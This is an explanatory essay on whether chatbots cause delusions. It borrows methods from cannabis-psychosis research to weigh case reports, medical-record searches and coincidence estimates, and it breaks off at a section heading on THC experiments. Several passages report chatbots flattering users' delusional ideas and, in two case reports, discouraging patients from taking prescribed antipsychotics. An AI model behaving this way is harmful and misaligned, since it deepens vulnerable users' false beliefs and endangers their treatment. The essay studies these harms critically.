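# Do chatbots cause delusions? What the cannabis and psychosis research shows about proving it

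## What it would mean for a chatbot to cause a delusion

AI-associated delusions are delusions that begin or worsen while a person is using a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Doctors, journalists and courts have described such cases since 2025. Some of the people had a long psychiatric history and others had none, and several cases ended in a death. Nobody has yet shown how far the chatbots were responsible.

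Psychiatrists have had a similar argument about cannabis. Since the 1980s they have known that cannabis users develop psychotic illness more often than other people do. They have disagreed ever since about how much of the difference the drug causes, because people already prone to psychosis may also be more likely to start using it. The same doubt applies to heavy chatbot use, and the methods researchers developed for cannabis are the obvious ones to try.

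### Delusion, psychosis and prodrome

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it and that others in their culture do not share. Psychosis is a broader term for a loss of contact with reality. It can involve delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing a voice in an empty room) or disordered thinking, and it can be brief or lasting. Schizophrenia is a lasting psychotic disorder and the outcome most cannabis studies measure.

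A first episode of psychosis often follows a prodrome, which is months or years of milder symptoms. According to *Prognosis of schizophrenia in persons with and without a history of cannabis*, these symptoms can be as unspecific as depression and anxiety, and most people who have them never develop schizophrenia, so a prodrome is hard to recognise at the time. It tends to fall in adolescence and early adulthood, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that chatbot use is heaviest at the same ages. Some people will therefore be talking to a chatbot every day when their first symptoms appear, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them.

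Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that the main diagnostic manuals do not define psychosis, and that the usual features of a delusion do not clearly distinguish it from superstition, religious experience or conspiracy belief. The belief that AI is conscious illustrates the problem. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that users and their relatives had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Clinical raters found delusions in 102 of the reports, and this belief was the most common theme, appearing in 47. Yet in a July 2026 YouGov poll, roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said that AI systems are already conscious. Because so many people hold this belief, it is a weak sign of illness on its own, and a rater has to look at what else the person believes and how fixed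 the belief has become.

Most chatbot reports describe delusions without hallucinations. The raters found hallucinations in only 6 of the 185 accounts. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) attribute this pattern to language models' power to shift beliefs and help build up a delusion. A written reply can give someone reasons and details that support a belief, but it has no comparable way of making them hear a voice. The accounts that do mention outright hallucinations tend to describe escalating use and lost sleep as well. The support group's form for relatives may also explain part of the pattern. It listed "psychosis" and "delusions" as kinds of harm and asked whether the person had thought the AI was alive, but it did not ask about hallucinations.

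### Two debates, forty years apart

The cannabis debate goes back to a 1987 study by Andréasson and colleagues, who followed 45,570 Swedish conscripts for 15 years. According to the review *Gone to Pot*, they found that the men who had smoked the most cannabis were the most likely to be hospitalized with a psychotic disorder. Groups in the Netherlands, Germany and New Zealand later reported similar links. Genetic studies then suggested that shared genes, and schizophrenia leading to cannabis use, play a larger role than cannabis leading to schizophrenia. *Cannabis and Psychosis*, a 2022 editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, still described causation as a matter of debate, but called cannabis a likely cause among several. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?*, a 2025 review, rated it highly likely that cannabis contributes.

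The chatbot debate started before there were any verified cases. In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial on the subject in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to PsyPost's summary, Østergaard argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis in people prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. The examples were imaginary, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), Østergaard wrote that the original concern had been speculation, but that case reports had since substantiated it. By then the proposed mechanism was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. On this account, the user offers a slightly odd idea,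 the chatbot supports it, and over many rounds the idea grows into a delusion.

Reports multiplied in 2025. In most of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues could date, the harm began between April and September of that year. Clinical descriptions followed. For example, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient with no personal or family history of mental illness, and Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' records.

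Experts have not settled whether chatbots cause delusions. Kumari and Otermans wrote in *Chatbot psychosis* (2026) that the phenomenon is "no longer just a hypothesis", though they relied largely on media reports and personal stories. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading such stories, but he told Harvard Gazette in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that it never came. Østergaard is "quite certain" of a causal link, but he said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

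Some psychiatrists question the term "AI psychosis". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Pharmaceutical Technology that it may be a misnomer because the cases showed delusions but none of the other hallmarks of psychosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), objects to the implication that AI directly causes the illness, and he prefers "AI-associated psychosis" in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*

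Nielsen and Osler add that the label lumps together conditions that need different treatment. One published definition covers any psychiatric symptom that gets worse after intensive chatbot use, which would include an anxious person's insomnia. Nielsen and Osler concede that the term is politically useful because it draws attention to the companies' responsibility for their designs. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a familiar name might also prompt doctors to ask about chatbots. "AI-associated delusions" is somewhat less useful for these purposes, but it describes what observers have mostly seen without assuming a cause.

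### Four claims in one word

*Cannabis and Psychosis* describes a test for causation in which an exposure caused a psychosis if the psychosis would not have occurred without it. The test compares a person's actual life with the life the same person would have led unexposed. Nobody can observe the unexposed life, so every study has to find a substitute for it. Imagining that life is still useful because it helps distinguish four claims that people make with the word "cause".

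A chatbot *starts* a psychosis if the person would never have had one without the chatbot. In Torous's typology of four possible roles for chatbots, a "catalyst" triggers symptoms in someone with no previous psychotic illness. Torous considers this very rare and very hard to prove. A clean medical history does not prove that a chatbot started the psychosis, because even a lifelong illness has a first episode, and the person's record may be clean until then. Quick recovery does not prove it either, because psychiatrists have long known of psychoses that begin suddenly, without an apparent trigger, and clear up within weeks.

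A chatbot *brings a psychosis forward* if the person would have fallen ill anyway, but later. In a 2026 UCSF article, Sarma raised the possibility that some patients were always going to get sick and the chatbot made it happen sooner. That can be a serious harm, since someone who falls ill at 19 may miss out on an education they would have finished by 30. To tell this apart from a psychosis that the chatbot started, researchers would have to follow people long enough for cases among the unexposed to catch up. If the same share of heavy users and of everyone else had fallen ill after thirty years, the chatbots would have changed when people fell ill but not how many did.

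A chatbot *worsens or prolongs* a psychosis if, without it, the episode would have come at the same time but been milder or shorter, or had lighter consequences. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing an established illness well, then starts a make-believe romance with a chatbot, stays up all night with it, sleeps less and withdraws from other people. The damage here comes from lost sleep and isolation, and the chatbot could cause it without endorsing any false belief. Torous treats separately the case in which a chatbot helps to write the story that a person then acts on, as with the man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. If he would have been deluded without the chatbot but would have stayed at home, then the chatbot worsened his psychosis in this sense too.

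The weakest claim is that the chatbot *only supplies the theme*. Without it, the person would have had the same illness at the same time and with the same severity, but with a delusion about something else. Psychiatry has long recorded delusions that take their themes from technology. In an account from 1810, which Nielsen and Osler cite, James Tilly Matthews believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Later patients received messages from the radio or the television, and no one concludes from this that television causes schizophrenia. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) places chatbots in this history but acknowledges that, unlike books and films, they converse. This difference is important because a patient who hears messages in a news broadcast has to supply their content, whereas a chatbot can return new material that fits the delusion. That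 material might change the course of the illness, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that existing evidence had not yet ruled out the possibility that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied.

Separating these claims reduces some of the disagreement. Torous and Sarma doubt that chatbots often start a psychosis in people with no vulnerability. That is compatible with Østergaard's hypothesis, which from the beginning was about people prone to psychosis and covered delusions that a chatbot maintains as well as those it triggers.

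### Why an association can mislead

If heavy users of something are ill more often, the use may be causing the illness, but there are three other possible explanations. In confounding, something else leads to both the use and the illness. In reverse causation, the illness or its early stage leads to the use. Self-medication is the form of reverse causation in which people start using something to relieve symptoms or distress. The arrows below mean "leads to".

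| | Cannabis | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | cannabis use → psychosis | chatbot use → delusions |
| Confounding | cannabis use ← inherited risk → psychosis | chatbot use ← loneliness → delusions |
| Reverse causation | early psychosis → cannabis use | early psychosis → chatbot use |
| Self-medication | early symptoms → wish for relief → cannabis use | early symptoms → wish for an explanation → chatbot use |

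Researchers have long debated these explanations for the link between cannabis and psychosis. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* contrasts confounding and self-medication with the view that cannabis triggers schizophrenia in vulnerable people. Genes are a difficult confounder because they are present before both the drug use and the illness. Showing that a teenager smoked cannabis before falling ill therefore doesn't rule out an inherited risk of both.

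Each explanation has a plausible counterpart for chatbots. Kumari and Otermans think it highly likely that loneliness, low self-esteem and stress make people more susceptible to extensive chatbot use and then to delusional beliefs. Sarma illustrates reverse causation with a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when becoming manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and a sudden appetite for chatbot conversation might be the same sort of sign. Remarks by Julia Sheffield of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) suggest something close to self-medication. She described people in the first stages of psychosis as "hungry for answers" about the strange things happening to them, and a chatbot always gives an answer.

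Sheffield also thinks that the answers could make the psychosis worse. A person can turn to a chatbot because of early symptoms and then deteriorate because of its replies. Proof that the symptoms came first would count heavily against the claim that the chatbot started the illness, but not against the claim that it made the illness worse.

### Odds ratios and attributable fractions

Researchers usually report the strength of a link as an odds ratio, which is the odds of illness among the exposed divided by the odds among the unexposed. In an invented town of 10,000 young adults, 2,000 use chatbots heavily. Over ten years, 40 of the heavy users and 80 of the other 8,000 develop a psychotic illness. The odds are 40 to 1,960 among heavy users, or 0.0204, and 80 to 7,920 among the rest, or 0.0101, so the odds ratio is about 2.02. A ratio of 1 would mean no link. When an illness is this rare,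 the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the risks, which here are 2% and 1%. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* pooled ten studies of cannabis and found an odds ratio of 2.88 for schizophrenia or psychosis-like events.

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure, if the exposure is a cause. Had the town's heavy users run the same 1% risk as everyone else, 20 of them would have fallen ill instead of 40. The excess is 20 cases out of 120, or about 17%. The general formula, with *p* for the share of cases who were exposed and *RR* for the ratio of the risks, gives the same result:

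*p* × (*RR* − 1) / *RR* = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The fraction depends on how common the exposure is. If 6,000 people in the town used chatbots heavily and the risk per person stayed the same, the fraction would rise to 37.5%. Something like this may have happened with cannabis in Denmark. *Cannabis and Psychosis* reports that the share of schizophrenia attributable to cannabis use disorder rose from about 2% before 1995 to about 8% after 2010, as the disorder became more common and the drug stronger.

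If the exposure only brought a case forward into the ten years, the calculation treats it as a case that would never have happened without the exposure. The calculation also assumes that the exposure is a cause, and the odds ratio cannot show whether it is.

### Causes that need a predisposition

To see why, suppose that some people in the invented town had a predisposition, meaning a raised risk of psychosis, before they used any chatbot. Two different situations would then produce the same totals.

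| People who fall ill | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots have no effect; predisposed people use them more** | | |
| Predisposed | 33 of 600 | 44 of 800 |
| Not predisposed | 7 of 1,400 | 36 of 7,200 |
| **Chatbots raise the risk, but only in predisposed people** | | |
| Predisposed | 31 of 200 | 44 of 800 |
| Not predisposed | 9 of 1,800 | 36 of 7,200 |
| **Total in either situation** | 40 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 |

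In the upper half of the table, a predisposed person has a 5.5% risk with or without the chatbot, so the odds ratio of 2.02 comes entirely from confounding. In the lower half, heavy use raises a predisposed person's risk from 5.5% to 15.5%, while people without the predisposition have a 0.5% risk with or without it. In both situations, a doctor who saw only the cases would see many predisposed patients and could easily conclude that the predisposition was the real cause.

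A chatbot could cause delusions even if it did so only in people who were already vulnerable, just as peanuts cause fatal reactions only in people with an allergy. *Cannabis and Psychosis* describes such factors as component causes, conditions that jointly bring about an illness. Cannabis is neither necessary nor sufficient for psychosis, but it can still be a component cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism of this kind for chatbots, in which the user's vulnerabilities interact with features such as sycophancy. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a similar pattern in social media research, where heavy users held more conspiracy beliefs, but the link depended on how inclined they already were to see conspiracies.

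The small number of known cases is evidence against the idea that chatbots can cause psychosis in anybody. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they cause it only in people with a rare predisposition, since there would then be few cases however many people used chatbots. This seems to weaken a sceptical argument from Nielsen and Osler, who suggest that if chatbots could induce psychosis from nothing, their enormous uptake should have produced far more cases, and that chatbots more probably aggravate existing problems. Aggravating an existing problem is also a way of causing harm. Nielsen and Osler have a stronger case when they object to naming an illness after one component, and compare "AI-induced psychosis" with a diagnosis of "job loss psychosis".

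A single case can also be attributed to more than one component cause. If 20 people fell ill only because they had both an inherited risk and a chatbot habit, removing either would have prevented all 20, so it makes no sense to divide the cases between the genes and the chatbot. Of the two, a chatbot company can change only its product.

### Where the comparison with cannabis breaks down

THC, the compound mainly responsible for the cannabis high, is the same molecule regardless of who takes it or what they believe. Cannabis on sale has become stronger, but a laboratory can measure by how much. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has typed, so two people who use one for the same number of hours can have very different exposures. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of dose.

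Because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, the illness can also shape the exposure. A user with a budding delusion types it in, the reply builds on it, and the user's next message goes further. Au Yeung and colleagues describe this as belief amplification in both directions. With cannabis, reverse causation mainly means that symptoms affect who takes up the drug and how often they use it. With chatbots it can recur at every message, so establishing whether the use or the symptoms came first will not remove it.

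A chatbot's maker, unlike a cannabis grower, can change the product for every user overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that an update to its model GPT-4o had made it too sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues collected reports that cluster from that month onward, but they note that growing use might also explain the timing. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI later made GPT-5 less agreeable, then restored some of the friendliness within weeks, after users complained that it was cold. Such changes let researchers compare the periods before and after, but they also mean that a study lasting several years may end up describing a chatbot that no longer exists.

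For cannabis, the comparison is with a life without cannabis. People who never use a chatbot may become hard to find, since ChatGPT alone has about 900 million users a week. A life without chatbots may also be the wrong comparison for decisions about design. A company choosing how agreeable to make its chatbot needs to know what would have happened to the same user if the chatbot had replied differently. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so a reply that appears to encourage one has not necessarily left the user worse off than a blunt correction would have.

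## Case reports and searches of medical records

Doctors described psychosis in cannabis users long before anyone compared users with non-users. The *Journal of Mental Science* published "Insanity from Hasheesh" in 1903, and by the 1980s psychiatrists were using "cannabis psychosis" as a diagnosis. NDARC (1998), Australia's National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre, said the diagnosis would have to mean a psychosis that follows heavy cannabis use, goes away after the person stops, and would not have occurred without the drug. A doctor can check the first two conditions in a single patient, but can't check whether the psychosis would have occurred anyway.

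### The dispute over "cannabis psychosis"

In 1990 Graham Thornicroft, then at London's Institute of Psychiatry, reviewed the evidence in *Cannabis and Psychosis*, a paper with the same title as the 2022 editorial, and found no convincing support for a separate diagnosis. According to *Untoward Mental Effects of Cannabis*, Thornicroft objected that many studies did not distinguish the confusion of intoxication from psychosis in people whose minds were otherwise clear, counted isolated symptoms as a full psychotic illness, and did not weigh the evidence against the diagnosis along with the evidence for it.

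Thornicroft did accept that moderate to heavy doses of cannabis can set off short psychotic episodes. According to *Causal Association Between Cannabis and Psychosis* (2004), there was little dispute about that by then, but psychiatrists still disagreed about whether the drug could cause a lasting illness.

Diagnostic manuals kept a version of the diagnosis, "substance-induced psychosis". *Substance-Induced Psychotic Disorders and Schizophrenia* explains that the American manual, DSM-5, distinguishes it from schizophrenia by whether the psychosis lasts more than a month after the last exposure. The one-month limit is somewhat arbitrary, and it makes the diagnosis depend on what happens after the person stops using the substance. Many people now judge chatbot cases in the same way.

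### What happened to the patients later

Most early case reports described patients recovering completely once they gave up cannabis. Arendt, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Cannabis-induced psychosis and subsequent schizophrenia-spectrum disorders*, noted that none of those studies had followed all its patients for more than three months after treatment. They used Denmark's national psychiatric register to follow 535 people treated for a cannabis-induced psychosis who had no earlier record of psychotic symptoms. Over an average of almost six years, 44.5% received a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, and 77% had another psychotic episode of some kind. Almost half of the schizophrenia-type diagnoses came more than a year after the first treatment.

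A larger Danish study, *Rates and Predictors of Conversion to Schizophrenia or Bipolar Disorder* (2017), covered 20 years and included 1,492 cases of cannabis-induced psychosis. It found that 41% later developed schizophrenia, and 47% developed either schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Rates differ widely between countries. *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5* gives 18% for Sweden, 21% for Scotland and 46% for Finland. In Norway, Rognli (2025), in *The transition from cannabis induced psychosis to primary psychosis*, found 36% over six years and questioned whether the diagnosis was valid.

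One explanation for the high rates is that many of these patients already had schizophrenia, and doctors blamed the drug because the patients had used it. Another is that the drug-induced episode is a step towards the later illness. *Rates and Predictors* favours the second explanation because, for all substances together, half of the schizophrenia diagnoses came more than three years after the first episode, which seems too long for a simple misdiagnosis. But a patient who keeps using cannabis may get the drug-induced label again at the next episode, and that would delay a schizophrenia diagnosis even if the first label was wrong.

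It is more informative to compare cannabis-induced psychoses with psychoses that involved no drug. Psychiatric News (2019) reported a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which 34% of people with a cannabis-induced psychosis were later diagnosed with schizophrenia, compared with 36% of people whose first psychosis was brief, atypical or unspecified. If cannabis had been the whole cause, the people who had taken it should have had a much better outlook than the other group. *Transition rates to schizophrenia and early intervention effectiveness*, a more recent trial, reported a worse outcome for them, with a rate of 38% against 20% for brief psychotic disorder. Continued cannabis use might account for some of this. *Substance-Induced Psychoses* cites a study in which patients who gave up cannabis completely had no relapses, although those who manage to quit may have been less ill to begin with.

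The size of the association depends heavily on the comparison group. *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence* cites an Ontario study in which people who had visited an emergency department with cannabis-induced psychosis were 84 times as likely as the general population to later be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Almost no one in the general population has ever had a psychosis of any kind, so this figure mostly shows that people who have had one psychosis are more likely to have another.

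These findings don't rule out a role for cannabis. *Prediction of onset of substance-induced psychotic disorder* (2019), which used Swedish registers, concluded that when schizophrenia follows a drug-induced psychosis, the drug has probably triggered it in a highly vulnerable person. The drug may also make the illness start earlier. In the study by Arendt and colleagues, men with a history of cannabis-induced psychosis were typically 24.6 years old when first diagnosed with schizophrenia, compared with 30.7 for other men. Part of that gap would be expected even if cannabis had no effect, because cannabis users tend to be young.

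The registers show that a doctor who sees a patient recover within months cannot tell whether the episode was a passing reaction or the start of a long illness. No published chatbot case has been followed for as long as it took to settle this for the Danish patients.

### Four chatbot cases

Lists of chatbot cases can include entries that are not case reports. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 synthesis, "Case 21" is an expert letter about people at risk in general and "Case 22" is a literature review. The most useful reports describe one patient whom the authors or their colleagues treated, and some include the patient's conversation with the chatbot.

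*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but no earlier psychosis or mania. She was taking a prescription stimulant for the ADHD. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned that it could never replace her brother, but told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it reassured her that she was not crazy. Hours after another sleepless night with the chatbot, she entered a psychiatric hospital believing that she could communicate with her brother.

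Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard report the case that is hardest to attribute to an earlier illness. A man in his twenties, with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness, used ChatGPT intensively while writing his master's thesis, and gradually began using it for personal matters and self-development. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

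*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who also had no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights while talking at length with GPT-4o. The transcript contains some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but most of it strongly encouraged his ideas. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT replied that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he declined it, citing a chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin consider the recreational drugs the more likely cause of the episode.

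In a fourth case, the psychosis clearly came before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes the treatment of a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His symptoms improved little in six weeks of treatment, and he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. A support worker learned that Noah had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and had encouraged him to skip doses.

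### Stopping and restarting

When doctors suspect that a medicine has caused a side effect, they can withdraw the medicine and see whether the problem goes away. If the patient later takes it again and the problem returns, their suspicion becomes much stronger. This method works well for problems such as a rash that appears within hours of each dose. But it requires that the problem would not have cleared up by itself at that moment and that nothing else changed along with the medicine, and in the chatbot cases a lot else changed.

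| Case | What accompanied the heavy chatbot use | What accompanied the recovery | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Prescription stimulant, lost sleep | Hospital, antipsychotics, no stimulant | Relapse within about three months |
| Østergaard | Work on a master's thesis | Hospital, benzodiazepines (sedatives) | Well and in full-time work seven months after discharge |
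| Shah and Morrin | Four recreational drugs, lost sleep, debt, stress at work | Hospital, olanzapine, sleeping pills, therapy, no recreational drugs | Further recovery, partly without olanzapine |
| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Existing psychosis, skipped antipsychotic doses | Long-acting antipsychotic injections, weekly education sessions, a peer group | Weaker delusions after about three months |

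Other changes could explain the relapse in the first case, which otherwise looks like the best evidence that ChatGPT contributed. The woman's delusions about her brother returned after she went back to ChatGPT, but her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both the stimulant and an antidepressant, and she had just lost sleep again during air travel. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which they take as support for the view that its role might be coincidental.

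The timing also suggests that lack of sleep was a cause. Both episodes came shortly after she had gone without sleep, and before the second she had been having long conversations with ChatGPT, apparently without delusions. The chatbot could still have contributed to the first episode by keeping her up for another night. A doctor could separate these influences only by reintroducing them one at a time, which would be unethical because it would mean trying to make the patient psychotic again.

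The other cases contain no restart, only improvement during treatment. Ward staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into the care plan of Shah and Morrin's patient, but he was also sleeping, taking olanzapine and staying off drugs. He later refused olanzapine and kept recovering while still using chatbots very little. This suggests he no longer needed the antipsychotic, but it doesn't show whether avoiding chatbots helped. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's case, the improvement closely followed the injections, and chatbot use fell over the same months.

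Recovery may also be due to the kind of episode. Two of these patients were manic, and the first may have been. Manic episodes usually end, even if nobody identifies the trigger. *Substance-Induced Psychoses* cites a study of cannabis patients in which 7.7% of those whose psychosis was mainly a disturbance of mood later developed an independent psychotic disorder, compared with half of the others. One might therefore expect a good result seven months after a first manic episode, with or without a chatbot.

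### Two searches of medical records

Individual cases get published because someone found them striking. Searching all of a health service's records avoids that kind of selection, and researchers have done this twice for chatbots.

Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, they report that two assessors identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

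Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of these, 73 had a psychotic disorder and notes that mentioned AI. Two raters judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of these patients and was neutral, such as looking up recipes, in 17. The other 28 had a delusion about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

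Of the 28 patients in the first group, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Using Torous's typology, the raters classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as a "catalyst" in previously healthy people in 3. In 6 more, AI had become the object of the delusion. So the raters thought a chatbot had started at most 3 of the 17 first episodes.

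Both searches depend on what staff wrote down. Petrova (2026) points out in *AI and mental health* that Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Only 126 of the 53,974 patients had notes that mentioned them. If just one patient in ten used a chatbot, the notes missed about 98% of the users. Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the known cases the tip of the iceberg. There could well be many more harmful cases, but the notes probably missed a larger share of the ordinary use, since a clinician has little reason to record that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe. The ratio of harmful to harmless use in the records is therefore weak evidence of the ratio among patients.

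The same problem affects the finding about first episodes. Doctors take a full history from a newly psychotic patient and look for anything that might have set off the illness, but they may not ask the same questions of someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis makes people particularly vulnerable to chatbots. They may be right, but more thorough questioning of new patients would produce a similar pattern.

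The Vanderbilt study has a more basic problem. Its raters put patients in the category "psychosis-worsening chatbot use" only if they had already concluded from the notes that the chatbot made things worse, so the study can describe these patients but cannot test whether chatbots worsen psychosis. The Danish criteria were looser and included patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot, so in some of the 11 cases the chatbot could have supplied only the theme. The Vanderbilt raters placed nobody in the typology's "coauthor" role, where user and chatbot build up a harmful story together. A rater would usually need to read what was said to recognise that role, and clinical notes seldom include the conversation.

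Bergson and colleagues also report that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They connect this with that model's sycophancy but say that their design cannot establish causation. The notes they searched cover about 40 months, 23 of them after the release. If cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in those 23 months, so the length of that period alone does not account for the 24.

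But chatbot use was not spread evenly over the period either. The search began the day after ChatGPT's public launch, when hardly any patients can have been using it. If use was on average four and a half times as common after GPT-4o's release as before, the risk per user did not change. Doctors were also hearing more about the subject, and Aarhus University attributes part of the rise in its own records to greater awareness among staff. If the neutral users cluster after May 2024 just as strongly, growth in use and attention would be enough to explain the pattern, but the paper does not break them down by date.

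Nobody knows how many of the Vanderbilt patients used a chatbot, so the figure of 28 in 215,712, or 0.013%, is not a rate of AI-associated delusions among chatbot users. It also doesn't support OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the paper says the two converge. The two figures measure different things in different groups, and OpenAI's is more than five times as high.

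### How many cases would occur by coincidence

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many people would have a first psychosis during heavy chatbot use even if chatbots were harmless. *Familial predisposition for psychiatric disorder* followed Danes born between 1955 and 1990 for a total of 21.9 million person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year). In that time, 6,476 of them received treatment for schizophrenia or a related disorder:

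6,476 / 21,900,000 ≈ 30 per 100,000 people per year

OpenAI's figures, as Shah and Morrin cite them, imply about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025. If these users fall ill at the Danish rate, then the number who do so each year by coincidence is:

800,000,000 × 30 / 100,000 = 240,000

That is about 4,600 a week. Most of these people would be casual users, whom nobody would think of as chatbot cases. If one user in a hundred talks to ChatGPT for hours a day, there would be 2,400 coincidental cases a year among these heavy users, or 1,200 in six months. If one in ten of them worked the chatbot into their delusions, that would make 120 in six months. For comparison, raters found delusions in 102 of the Human Line Project's reports, and most of the reports with a known date began within a six-month period.

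The two assumed shares are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. The Danish rate may not hold worldwide. It also leaves out mania and brief psychoses, which are prominent among the chatbot cases, so the true number of coincidences could be higher. Even so, coincidence could produce a few hundred reports, so their number alone is not evidence that chatbots cause delusions.

It is not evidence of safety either. If heavy use doubled the risk, there would be 4,800 cases a year among heavy users instead of 2,400, but the published reports could look the same because only a small, unknown share of cases reach a support group or a journal. Hospitals would not notice the difference. If one person in a hundred is a heavy user, doubling their risk raises the total number of first psychoses by 1%. Torous never saw the expected wave of patients, which rules out a very large effect but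 not thousands of additional cases worldwide.

### What cases can still show

Østergaard made case reports the first of three tracks for research on chatbots, according to Aarhus University. Such reports can reveal a pattern that nobody was looking for and suggest how it might come about. For example, in two of the four cases above, from different hospitals, a chatbot advised against medication, which can worsen a psychosis without making any delusion more convincing. Doctors can also easily ask about such advice. The evidence is still incomplete, because Shah and Morrin's patient refused olanzapine again when he was no longer relying on ChatGPT, so he might have refused it the first time anyway.

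A single case can come close to proving causation when each step is already well understood. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors have long known that bromide poisoning can cause psychosis, so the main open question was why the patient took it. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of how often a flattering conversation leads to a delusion. For that reason, *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, treats the chatbot cases as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms, not as proof that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

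Cases can also be evidence against general claims. If the patient history that Munkholm and Østergaard took is accurate, AI-associated delusions can occur in people with no known mental illness and no family history of one. The patient may still have had a predisposition that nobody had noticed.

Chat logs give these reports a complete record of the exposure, which cannabis cases never had. In the case of the woman who looked for her brother, the log shows that she raised the idea of a digital survivor. The chatbot at first partly resisted the idea, then supplied material that made it more believable. This suggests that the chatbot did not introduce the idea, but may have strengthened it.

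A log also lets people try the same words on another system. After recovering, Shah and Morrin's patient entered the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. This was only one reply to one prompt, and it cannot show that he would have taken the advice. It does show that a chatbot could have responded differently from GPT-4o, which had encouraged him.

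## Experiments with THC and with chatbots

To test whether different chatbot replies lead to different beliefs, researchers have to assign the replies at random. In large groups, random assignment spreads inherited risk, loneliness and early symptoms about evenly, so if one group ends up with stranger beliefs, the replies are the likely reason. Cannabis researchers have run randomized experiments with THC for more than twenty years.

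### What THC does within hours

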